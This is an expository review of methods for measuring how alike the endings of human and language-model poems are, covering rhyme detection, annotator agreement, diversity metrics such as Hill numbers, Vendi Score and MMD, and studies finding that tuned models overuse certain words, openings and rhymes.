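### Ends of lines and ends of sentences

Some published measures sound as though they count the endings of poems but actually count something smaller. Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, use a ratio they call ending type diversity. For each line of a poem, software identifies the grammatical form of the last word, which in Korean is often a suffix that shows how a clause ends or connects to the next. The ratio is then

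$$f_{\text{div}}=\frac{\text{number of distinct line-ending forms}}{\text{number of lines}}$$

A poem of twenty lines that used eight forms would score 0.4. The researchers found that this ratio was among the most useful of their five features for telling human poems from machine-made ones. But a model could vary its line endings within every poem and still end all its poems on the same suffix. Measuring that would require calculating the ratio across the last lines of all the poems. The ratio also tends to fall as the set grows, so it can only be used to compare sets of equal size.

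The Korean study also measures how much line lengths vary within a poem, by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This measure has the same limitation, since a short line counts equally wherever it falls. It can't distinguish Whitman's abrupt last line, "And buried him where he fell," from a short line in the middle of a poem.

The largest study of human endings has a related problem, because it measures how sentences end rather than how poems end. In *A Sense of an Ending*, Piper (2018) looks at which words are most likely to come before a full stop in 75,000 twentieth-century poems, and sees very pronounced ways of ending in them. The study belongs to Piper's *Enumerations*, a larger project on literary quantity whose material includes more than three million punctuation marks. A full stop can come anywhere in a poem, and a long poem has many of them, so only some of the sentences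 counted also end a poem.

Piper's design has one advantage over a simple word count. It measures how often a given word comes before a full stop, so a word can't score highly just by being common. A count by the poet Robert Peake shows how much this matters. In *The dose makes the poison*, he counted the words of 395 contemporary poems, leaving out words like "the", and found that the most frequent were "time", "light" and "night". "Light" occurred 104 times, so at most 26% of the poems contained it.

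If the poems averaged twenty lines and "light" were spread evenly across their lines, it would appear in about 1.3% of last lines. Finding it in 10% of last lines would be evidence that poets save it for the end, while finding it in 1.3% would show only that they use the word often.

### Feeling and vocabulary at the end

Konle, Kröncke and colleagues (2024), in *The Flow of Emotions*, measured where emotions appear within poems. They used 6,619 poems from 20 German anthologies published between 1859 and 1911. Annotators marked joy, love, sadness, anger, fear and agitation line by line in 1,521 of the poems, and a language model trained on these annotations labelled the rest. The researchers then divided each poem into ten parts and checked which parts contained positive or negative emotion.

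They expected modernist poems to turn from positive to negative more often than the realist poems of the previous generation, and from negative to positive less often. They found no significant difference. In both periods, positive and negative emotion both increased towards the end of the poems. The increase was real but small, with a correlation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and differences in poem length didn't explain it.

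Human poets were already writing emotional last lines in the 1860s, so such lines are weak evidence that a machine wrote a poem. The direction of the emotional change is a more promising sign. Only about 12% of the realist poems and 10% of the modernist ones began with negative emotions and ended with positive ones. A model that made this shift in half its poems would be far above this baseline, although a fair comparison would need human poems in the same language and from a closer period.

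Another approach measures how much the vocabulary of an ending differs from that of the rest of the text. Mark Algee-Hewitt, Anna Mukamal and J.D. Porter developed it for fiction in "The Affordances of Mere Length", a chapter from Stanford Literary Lab's *Short stories* project. According to the lab's *Presentation on the short story project* (2020), the corpus held 10,000 stories from women's magazines and the same number of novels, and the team compared how the two forms end.

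A version of the method that others have since used separates the last ten sentences of a story from everything before them. Software looks up an embedding for each word and averages the distance between the words of the ending and the words of the body:

$$D=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-b_j\rVert$$

The ending has *m* words with embeddings $e_i$, and the body has *k* words with embeddings $b_j$. A large *D* means that the ending's vocabulary differs from the body's, but any ten sentences will differ somewhat from the rest of a story. Calculating the same distance for ten sentences from the middle gives a baseline. Even a clear difference from that baseline would show only that the endings are distinctive within their stories. It would not show whether they resemble one another, because *D* could be very large whether a thousand stories all ended at a wedding or each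 ended differently.

### How reliable is a rhyme detector?

The oldest method looks up both words in a pronouncing dictionary and compares their sounds from the last stressed vowel onwards. Its accuracy depends on the dictionary. *Deep-speare* (2018), which describes a program that writes sonnets, notes that the standard American dictionary wrongly rejects "sire" and "ire" as a rhyme, and also "queen" and "been". The second pair rhymes in many British accents but not in most American ones, so whether rejecting it is a mistake depends partly on the reader's accent.

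Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, tested RhymeTagger, a tool that needs no list of rhymes. It finds pairs of words that occur at the ends of nearby lines more often than chance would allow, learns which sounds such pairs share, and uses those patterns to label rhymes across the whole collection. To provide a human baseline, two experts first marked the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven languages. In English, their agreement was 0.88 on the F1 score, which combines the share of marked rhymes that are correct with the share of correct rhymes that are marked. RhymeTagger scored 0.86, almost as good as a second expert.

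The experts disagreed most about rhymes between distant lines and, to a lesser extent, about imperfect rhymes such as "memory" and "amity". The lines of a final couplet are adjacent, so agreement there is probably higher than 0.88. Imperfect rhymes can still cause disagreement. Edna St. Vincent Millay ends "Love Is Not All" by rhyming "food" with "would", which Kaplan and Blei classify as a slant rhyme.

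Such cases matter because the error rate may differ between human and model poems. Suppose half the poems in each group end in a rhymed couplet, but half of the human couplets use slant rhyme while all of the model's rhyme perfectly. A detector that catches every perfect rhyme and half the slant ones will report couplets in 50% of the model's poems and only 37.5% of the human ones, a difference due entirely to the detector. Recording slant and perfect rhymes separately, and checking a sample of each by ear, would reveal the error.

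### Can people agree on theme?

Agreement on theme is harder to measure and to reach. In the German study, two annotators worked through each poem independently before settling their differences. Their agreement was 0.75 on the gamma measure, where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call "quite solid for emotion annotation". The model the researchers trained scored between 0.62 for agitation and 0.79 for fear. Those scores are adequate for finding a trend across thousands of poems, but not for judging a single last line.

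Coders also need to know whose feelings they are recording. The German annotators marked emotions represented in the text, while Haider (2023), in *A Computational Stylistics of Poetry*, had experts and crowd workers mark the emotions that poems produce in readers. An elegy might represent sadness but leave the reader calm, so its ending could be coded as consoling under one method but not the other.

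None of these studies tested whether coders agree that a last line makes a general statement, which is perhaps the most important thematic device on the list. Anyone who tests it should correct for chance. If two coders each say "yes" to 90% of endings at random, they will agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Those two coders would have a kappa of about zero.

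### When a language model does the coding

Reading fifty thousand last lines by hand is impractical, so researchers may want to use a language model instead. Plecháč and colleagues tested this approach on rhyme. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 one worked example, a limerick, and asked each to list the rhymes in the English poems. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.67, far below both RhymeTagger and the experts. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

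The models missed rhymes that are spelled differently, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words that look alike but don't sound alike, such as "blue" and "glide". Plecháč and colleagues attribute these errors to the lack of any representation of sound, but that is probably only part of the explanation. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) cites a much smaller neural network from 2018 that identified rhymes with 97% accuracy and also had no explicit information about sound, though its developers had trained it for the task.

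A rarer mistake is the most serious for a count of endings. In a ballad where only alternate lines rhymed, one model reported rhymed couplets throughout, pairing "head" with "stallion" and "sounds" with "below 'em". It seems to have imposed a familiar rhyme scheme on a poem that didn't follow it. A coder biased toward closing couplets will find formulaic endings even in poems that don't have them.

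## Which measures show that a set of endings is too alike?

After coders have sorted a set of endings into types, the easiest measure is how often two endings are of the same type. Suppose a base model writes 100 poems whose endings fall into 20 types, such as a final question, a death or an object left behind, with five poems in each. Its developers then tune it on human preferences and give it the same prompts. The 100 new endings fall into only six types, with 60, 20, 5, 5, 5 and 5 poems.

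### The effective number of types

If $p_i$ is the share of endings that belong to type *i*, two endings drawn at random both belong to it with probability $p_i^2$, provided the first goes back before the second draw. Adding this up over all *S* types gives the chance of a match:

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i^2$$

Before tuning, the chance of a match is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. After tuning, it is 0.6² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.41. The inverse, 1/*C*, is the effective number of types, which is how many equally common types would give the same chance of a match. It falls from 20 to about 2.4.

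Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the type of the next ending, leads to a slightly different answer:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i\ln p_i$$

Raising *e* to the power *H* gives another effective number. This one also starts at 20 but falls only to 3.4, because entropy gives rare types more weight. Ecologists use both numbers to describe how many species live in a place, and treat them as members of one family, the Hill numbers:

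$$N_q=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{S}p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The higher the order *q*, the more the result depends on the most common types. For the tuned poems, order 0 counts the types and gives 6. As *q* approaches 1, the result approaches 3.4, the entropy version. Order 2 gives 2.4, and at very high orders the result approaches 1.7, which is one divided by the largest share. The "effective numbers" in two papers may therefore measure different things.

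An effective number also gives little information about the shape of the distribution. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the 617 answers that used a single metaphor for time, a river accounted for 85.1% of them, and no other metaphor had a similar share. Yet the effective number (the entropy version) was 1.86, close to the value for two equally common metaphors. They therefore read the effective number alongside the share of the most common type, which rises from 5% to 60% in the poems.

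With thousands of types, as when the types are words, researchers often report the share held by the top 1% of types instead:

$$T_{1\%}=\sum_{i=1}^{S/100}p_{(i)}$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ is the largest share, $p_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. Matthews and Hamilton used this measure for words and rhymes, but it depends heavily on the size of the collection. Under Zipf's law, a rough description of word frequencies, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. The top 1% of a 1,000-word vocabulary then makes up 39% of a text, while the top 1% of a 100,000-word vocabulary makes up 62%. Larger collections contain more distinct words, so they tend to look more concentrated even if writers' habits haven't changed.

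None of these numbers is too high or too low in itself. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's chance of a match by the human one:

$$R=\frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

If human poets' endings matched 5% of the time, the tuned model's ratio would be 8.2. The ratio can also fall below 1, which means the model's outputs are more varied than the human ones. On a set of programming problems, four models started out with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64.

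### The same move in different words

Lexical measures compare the words of the endings directly, without coding each ending by type. This takes less work but can rank sets wrongly by how alike their endings are. Suppose the most common type of ending after tuning is one in which an object keeps a trace of someone absent. The left column below has five invented endings of that type, and the right column has five from the untuned poems, each of a different type.

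| One closing type | Five closing types |
|---|---|
| *Her gloves stay curled.* | *The rent was due Monday.* |
| *The chair remembers his weight.* | *The river took the bridge.* |
| *A thumbprint marks grandmother's recipe.* | *Then the twins were born.* |
| *Your scarf smells of tobacco.* | *The dog was not impressed.* |
| *My phone saves Dad's last voicemail.* | *What does the moth want?* |

Distinct-*n* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the whole set that are different from one another:

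$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

No word occurs twice in the left set, so its distinct-1 is 25/25, or 1. In the right set, "the" occurs six times and "was" twice, so distinct-1 is 19/25, or 0.76. The left set therefore scores as more diverse, even though it is the repetitive one.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of different words that two endings share by the number that occur in either. The mean over all pairs of *n* endings is

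$$\bar J=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|W_i\cap W_j|}{|W_i\cup W_j|}$$

where $W_i$ is the set of words in ending *i*. It is 0 on the left and 0.13 on the right, so it makes the same mistake. If the researcher leaves out words like "the" and "was", as Matthews and Hamilton did, both sets score 0.

Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU compares a translation with reference translations by counting the sequences of one to four words that they share, and it penalises translations that are too short. Self-BLEU treats the rest of the set as the references for each text in turn, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains:

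$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}(s_i,\{s_j\}_{j\ne i})$$

Higher self-BLEU scores mean more repetition. Neither column repeats even a two-word sequence, so both score zero unless the software smooths the counts. Self-BLEU is a poor choice for endings in general because an eight-word last line contains only five four-word sequences. It is also slow, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts.

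The compression ratio is much faster. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing each repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{size of the original file}}{\text{size of the compressed file}}$$

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) compared such scores on news summaries by people and by six language models. Compression tracked most of the other word-based scores closely, so there is little point in reporting them all. Compression would easily catch a stock phrase like "in twilight's hush", but not the resemblance between the gloves and the scarf. Gzip finds repetition only within about 32,000 characters, or some 700 last lines, so in a larger file the order of the poems affects the result.

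Shaib and colleagues also replaced each word with its part of speech before compressing. With this version, they found more differences between human and model summaries than with any other score they tried. It might detect the repetition on the left, where every line begins with a determiner, a noun and a present-tense verb. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) also counts recurring grammatical templates as a sign of formulaic writing. But shared syntax is only a hint that endings are alike, since two lines with the same syntax can end their poems in quite different ways.

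### Measures that use embeddings

Embeddings are supposed to solve the problem of different words by representing meaning. The most common measure that uses them is the mean distance between pairs:

$$\bar D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(e_i,e_j)$$

The distance *d* is usually cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. If an ideal encoder (the program that produces the embeddings) put endings of the same type at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the mean distance would fall from 0.96 before tuning to 0.60 after.

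It doesn't reliably show how many types there are, though. In a large set, going from 20 equally common types to 40 would raise it only from 0.95 to 0.975. A set split evenly between two types with opposite embeddings would score about 1, higher than the sets with 20 or 40 types.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 such measures on collections of 10,000 items. They varied how many categories each collection had, how evenly the items filled them and how far apart the categories were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly by diversity. The average correlation for mean distance was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy did best, at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The Vendi Score reached 0.77 and is easier to interpret.

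*The Vendi Score* (2022) extends the effective number of types to items that nobody has sorted. The software fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair of endings, from 0 to 1, and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of *K*/*n*. These are numbers that add up to one and play the part of the type shares:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

If endings of the same type have similarity 1 and all others 0, the eigenvalues equal the type shares, and the Vendi Score falls from 20 to 3.4, as the entropy version does. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) provides versions of the score for the other Hill numbers.

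Real encoders don't give such clean similarities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed. If every pair of endings from different types had a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi Score for the example would be 4.2 before tuning and 2.0 after. The drop is still visible, but a reader who took the scores literally would think the untuned model had about four ways to end a poem when it had twenty.

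Most encoders learn from web prose, often to match search queries with documents, so they are best at recognising topics. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when the prompts differed, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.111, and two answers from different models 0.109. They conclude that a model's style adds almost nothing to similarity unless the answers also share a topic. The result could equally mean that the encoder barely detects style. Either way, an encoder that mainly recognises topics might miss that a model ends poems about harbours, watches and dogs in the same way.

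Some encoders are trained on style, but Su and colleagues confirmed that one of them can't measure variety of meaning, and a closing move involves both. Before relying on any encoder, a researcher could check whether it places "The chair remembers his weight" closer to the line about the scarf than to an unrelated line about a chair.

### What readers would count as different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) counts two answers as different only if a reader who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

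The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To score a model, they draw *k* answers to the same prompt and compare each new answer with a random member of every existing group. If the classifier finds a match, the answer joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. The score is the number of groups:

$$\text{distinct}_k=|\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}|$$

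where $c_i$ is the group of answer *i*. A companion score also takes account of quality, and gives no credit for an answer that repeats an earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts, including requests for stories, poems and riddles. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different ones on average and GPT-4o gave 2.9, while the small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight came from one university.

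Ten endings drawn from the 100 poems would contain 8.3 types on average before tuning and 3.6 after. A real classifier would count types less exactly. Zhang and colleagues report 79% accuracy in the main text and 71% in an appendix. If a classifier wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs, it would group all ten equivalent answers together only 12% of the time (0.79⁹), though near-copies are presumably easier to match.

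NoveltyBench also can't measure formulaic endings as it stands, because it compares whole answers to the same prompt. A poem about a harbour and a poem about a watch are useful to different readers, so they count as different under its definition even if they close in the same way. To adapt it, researchers would have to show people only the endings and ask whether they close in the same way.

### Length, sample size and form

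Longer texts look more repetitive. In the comparison by Shaib and colleagues, full news articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one, both ratios were about 2.27, so the difference came from length. Cutting a poem short would remove its ending, so a researcher comparing endings should first extract the ending window and then trim it from the front.

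Like the ratio for Korean line endings, distinct-*n* falls as a collection grows. If a writer drew words completely at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, distinct-1 would be about 0.96 for 100 eight-word endings and 0.69 for 1,000. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a version that corrects for this. It divides the number of different sequences, *U*, by the number that random drawing would produce:

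$$\text{EAD-}n=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{G}\right]}$$

*G* is the total number of sequences and *V* is the number of possible sequences. The correction assumes that all possible sequences are equally likely, which is far from true of English, so comparing sets of equal size is safer.

The number of types grows with the sample too. Rarefaction, another method from ecology, estimates how many types a smaller sample would have contained. If a set has *N* endings, of which $N_i$ belong to type *i*, a random sample of *m* endings contains on average

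$$E[S_m]=\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[1-\binom{N-N_i}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}\right]$$

types. The term subtracted from 1 is the chance that the sample misses type *i* altogether. The figures of 8.3 and 3.6 above come from this formula with *m* = 10. A researcher with 5,000 model poems and 300 human ones would reduce the larger set to *m* = 300 before comparing them.

The chance of a match has a different bias, because the formula for *C* lets an ending match itself. That hardly matters in a large set, but ten endings drawn from 20 equally common types would give an average *C* of 0.145, an effective number of about 7 instead of 20. Leaving out the self-matches removes the bias:

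$$\hat C=\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{N_i(N_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For the 100 poems, this lowers 0.05 to 0.040 and 0.41 to 0.404.

No formula corrects for similarity that a poetic form requires, such as a sonnet's final couplet or a villanelle's closing refrains. Haiku have so few words that sharing even one raises their Jaccard similarity a lot, which may partly explain why haiku were the most alike of the 15 forms in Matthews and Hamilton's poems. Researchers should therefore compare only poems of the same form and, if a collection mixes forms, calculate each measure within each form before averaging.

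### Varied but unlike human writing

A model's endings could be as varied as those of human poets without resembling them. Suppose human poets use the same 20 types of ending as the untuned model, equally often. A second tuned model also uses 20 types equally often, but none of them occurs in human poems. Each type might, for example, recommend a different product. The effective number is 20 for both the model and the human poets.

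Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets. With *x* and *x*′ for endings by the model, *y* and *y*′ for human ones, and *k* for a measure of similarity, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If *k* is 1 for endings of the same type and 0 otherwise, the first two terms are the chances that two endings from the same set match, and the last is twice the chance that a model's ending matches a human one. The first tuned model scores 0.41 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.36, and the model that recommends products scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0 = 0.10.

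MMD can't replace the effective number, because models with different problems can get the same score. The earlier model scored 0.10 because it had plenty of variety, but of the wrong kind. A model that used only human types, but concentrated on a few of them until its effective number fell to 6.7, would also score 0.10, though its problem would be too little variety. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both the variance of the stories' style and the MMD between their style and human style.

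Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, separate the two problems with a pair of scores:

$$F=e^{-a/\kappa},\qquad D=e^{-(W-a)/\kappa}$$

Here *a* is the average distance from a model's ending to the nearest human one, *W* is the smallest average distance the model's endings would have to move to reproduce the human distribution, and *κ* is the average distance between two human endings. Fidelity, *F*, is high when everything the model writes resembles something in the human set, and diversity, *D*, is high when the model covers the human set evenly. The results below assume that endings of different types are at distance 1.

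| Set of endings | Effective number | MMD² | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human poets | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned model with six human types | 2.4 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Tuned model that recommends products | 20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 |

The diversity of 0.48 reflects that 70% of the first tuned model's endings would have to change type to match the human distribution.

### Do the scores agree with people?

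Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran the closest test of whether diversity measures work on story endings. They gave crowd workers the first four sentences of a story and asked for five different one-sentence endings. The same workers then chose one of their endings and rephrased it five times. A good measure should give the different endings a higher diversity score than the rephrasings. With the best cut-off, distinct-*n* classified 77% of the sets correctly, Sentence-BERT embeddings 90%, and other people's ratings 95%.

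In a second experiment, Tevet and Berant generated story endings at different temperatures. This time, distinct-*n* correlated with temperature more strongly than human ratings did (0.76 against 0.69). They took this as evidence that temperature mostly changes wording rather than content. This result also weakens studies that use temperature as the standard of true diversity. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) partly does so, but it also checks its measure against human judgement.

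Later results depend on the material. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked people whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. For creative writing, the correlation with the majority view was 0.79 for embeddings, 0.70 for vocabulary, 0.66 for the NoveltyBench classifier and 0.19 for compression. With only 15 pairs, the differences among the top three mean little. The low score for compression is unsurprising, since two short texts contain very little for gzip to compress.

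*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) found that even word-overlap scores such as BLEU correlated strongly with human ratings of alternative story branches. This is compatible with Tevet and Berant's result, because they deliberately had their workers vary the wording. Word overlap is a reasonable proxy when stories differ in both plot and vocabulary, but it is likely to fail on formulaic endings, where the model changes the nouns to suit the subject while repeating the same closing move.

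Measures that sort items into groups have the most encouraging result. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three annotators sorted ideas for scientific hypotheses into groups, and an automatic grouping measure had a correlation of 0.92 with their counts. The test covered only ten batches, and hypotheses are very different from poems.

Human judgements also have problems. Tevet and Berant noticed that people struggle with more than ten texts at once, and that they give varied sets low diversity ratings when the writing is bad. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) offers the same explanation for a training method whose stories were rated relatively less diverse by people than by an automatic measure. Shaib and colleagues used no human judgements, so their study shows which measures overlap but not which are right. None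 of these studies asked people to compare the last lines of poems.

### A short list for endings

The main measure should be the chance that two endings drawn at random without replacement from the same set have the same coded type. It should be calculated for both the model and a human baseline. The same counts also give the effective number of types and the share of the most common type. A result such as "two endings match 41% of the time" needs no technical explanation, and the measure works across poems on different subjects. However, the result partly depends on the categories. If coders merged the 20 types into ten pairs, the untuned model's effective number would drop to 10 even if its poems stayed the same. Coders therefore have to fix the categories in advance and use the same ones for every set.

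MMD from the human set, calculated with the same codes, shows whether the model's types of ending are also the ones people use. Part-of-speech compression needs no coders and can reveal repeated phrasing that the coders' categories don't capture. The sets being compared need the same number of poems and ending windows of equal length.

The Vendi Score is worth adding as a check on the coders. If it falls sharply while the coded types stay varied, someone should read the most similar endings to find out why. Distinct-*n*, self-BLEU and mean embedding distance can be omitted. The first two mostly duplicate compression results or fail on short lines, and mean embedding distance barely changes when the number of types doubles.

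## Do tuned models write poems that are too alike?

Tuned models do largely write poems that are too alike, at least in their words, openings and rhymes. In the biggest studies, the models repeatedly use a small set of each. There is much less evidence about endings, because these studies mostly count features of whole poems. Only one of the studies compares a tuned model with its own base model.

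### A million poems

If every poem in a study answers the same prompt, the poems may resemble each other only because they echo its wording. To avoid this, Matthews and Hamilton had models write the prompts too. Nineteen models each wrote one prompt for every combination of 15 forms and 248 subjects, 70,680 in all, and 16 of the models then answered every prompt. These 16 were all their developers' final tuned versions and are small by current standards, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

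Every model overused "light", and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65% of its poems. Other overused words varied by model. "World" appeared in up to 63% of poems from the Qwen3 models, "quiet" in 66% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, and "heart" in nearly half of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Every model had at least one word besides "light" that appeared in a third or more of its poems.

Stock openings were less common than stock words, but the poems' subjects explain them even less well. Besides Ministral's "in twilight's hush", there was GPT-OSS's "in the hush", which began 7.9% of its poems. Six of the most frequent openings started with "beneath the", followed by "weight", "boughs", "moon's", "sky", "hush" or "oak". Gemma 3 alone often began with dust motes. Every other stock opening appeared in poems from at least two model families.

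The models also gave their poems titles without being asked, and often repeated them. "The Weight of Light" was the title of 1,219 poems by 11 models, and seven of the ten most common titles began with "The Weight of".

Matthews and Hamilton also measured how many content words are shared by two poems of the same form and subject. The average overlap was 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen3 models and about 0.096 for both OLMo models, although one OLMo model is more than four times the size of the other. Model family seems to matter more than size here. We can't tell from these scores how much of the overlap is a fault, because two human elegies about the sea would share some words too, and the researchers didn't calculate a score for human poems.

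At the other extreme, every family used words that no other family did. Only Gemma wrote "initially" or "relatively", and Qwen3 models put the non-word "unrelentless" in 20 poems. Some of the rare words are errors, such as OLMo's "unwavsystem", which is apparently "unwav'ring" with a stray piece of formatting in place of the apostrophe. Many of Ministral's unique words are French. Still, the models didn't lack words, though this doesn't establish whether the rare ones reflect an ability that the models seldom use.

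### The same few rhymes

The models also use many different rhymes but repeat a small share of them heavily. Matthews and Hamilton counted a rhyme when a pronouncing dictionary matched the last words of two lines that were at most two lines apart. Qwen3 4B produced the fewest different rhyming pairs, 9,817, while Gemma 3 27B produced 20,077. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 30.7% and 49.8% of each model's rhymes. The share was highest for Gemma 3 4B, so roughly 100 to 200 word pairs made up about half of that model's rhymes.

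In 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, the most common 1% of rhyme pairs made up only 11.87% of rhymes. The gap was similar for content words. The most common 1% made up 46.3% to 61.5% of content-word occurrences in the models' poems and 24.89% in the human ones.

These human figures make the models look worse than they are. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, nearly 50 times as many as the 1,442 in the human set, and the top 1% of rhyming pairs tends to make up a larger share of the rhymes in a larger collection. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge the difference in size but don't cut the model sets down to match. By a rough calculation, if a model had 20,000 rhyming pairs whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, the top 1% would make up 56% of the rhymes in its full collection. They would make up only about a third in a sample of a few thousand rhymes, which is about what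 the human set might contain. Size could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The human set probably contains many free-verse poems, where nearby lines may rhyme by accident. Accidental rhymes are likely to be more varied than deliberate ones like "night" and "light", so they would also lower the human figure. A better comparison would use only rhymed poems and the same number from each source.

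### Rhyming when nobody asked

While those figures concern which rhymes a model uses, *Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) examines how often it rhymes at all. Heuser collected 15,018 poems from nine models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The 22 prompts asked for rhyme, asked for a kind of verse that doesn't rhyme, or left the choice open. Software counted a poem as rhymed if it had at least four rhyming lines in ten. This rule agreed well with people's labels for 1,000 human poems, with 88% precision and 90% recall.

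When the prompt left rhyme open, 95% of the models' poems rhymed, and no model fell below 93%. Human poets never rhymed that often in the four centuries Heuser examined. Between 84% and 91% of their poems rhymed in the periods before the late nineteenth century, and only 4% of postwar poets' poems did. Two of the six open prompts asked for four-line stanzas or two-line groups, which may have suggested traditional verse. But the overall rate was so high that the plainer prompts, such as "Write a poem", must also have produced mostly rhymed poems.

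When the prompt called for unrhymed verse, the models still rhymed 53% of the time on average, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. Some prompts banned rhyme outright, but others asked for blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman, and a model could rhyme in response to those because it misunderstood the request rather than ignored it. Every model except ChatGPT tended to answer a request for blank verse with rhyme.

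One possible explanation is that the training data contain too much rhymed poetry. Heuser checked which human poems from several well-known collections were likely to be in the data, and found that they didn't rhyme significantly more than the rest. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the check covered published literary poems but not the song lyrics, greeting cards and amateur verse that a model would also have been trained on.

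### The one comparison with a base model

Heuser also gave models the first five lines and total length of a human poem and had them complete it. This avoids mentioning rhyme and also works with base models, which can complete a text. Heuser dropped completions that closely matched the original, since the model had probably memorised the poem.

In the test, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 60% of the time when completing poems by postwar poets, and the base version about 10%. The human rate was 4%. The tuned version also rhymed more than the base version when completing poems from every earlier period.

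This is the best evidence that tuning itself changes how a model writes verse. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from something that happened afterwards. The comparison doesn't show which step was responsible, because the tuned version had been through all of them. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the prompt included an instruction to imitate the poem's style and theme, which a base model may not follow or may treat as more text to continue. If some of its completions drifted into prose, that would lower its rhyme rate for reasons unrelated to how it writes verse. Rhyme is also only one feature, so the tuned model's completions could rhyme more and still differ from each other in other ways.

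### Quatrains, and not knowing when to stop

An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024), described what it called a default poetic mode. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 5,760 poems in 24 styles and on about 40 subjects, and compared them with 3,692 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. Quatrains made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, but only 17% of the human ones. About 90% of each model's poems contained at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of the human poems. In a hand-annotated sample, over 60% of the models' poems were mainly iambic, compared with just under 40% of the human ones.

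In all the common rhyme schemes for quatrains (ABAB, AABB, ABCB and ABBA), the last line completes a rhyme, so a poem in rhymed quatrains ends on a rhyme whatever its last line means. By Barbara Herrnstein Smith's standard this is weak closure, because every stanza ends the same way. If the stanzas stay regular to the end, the meaning has to provide most of the closure. We would therefore expect the last lines of tuned models' poems to mention death and light often and to make many general statements, but this is a prediction from her theory and not a finding.

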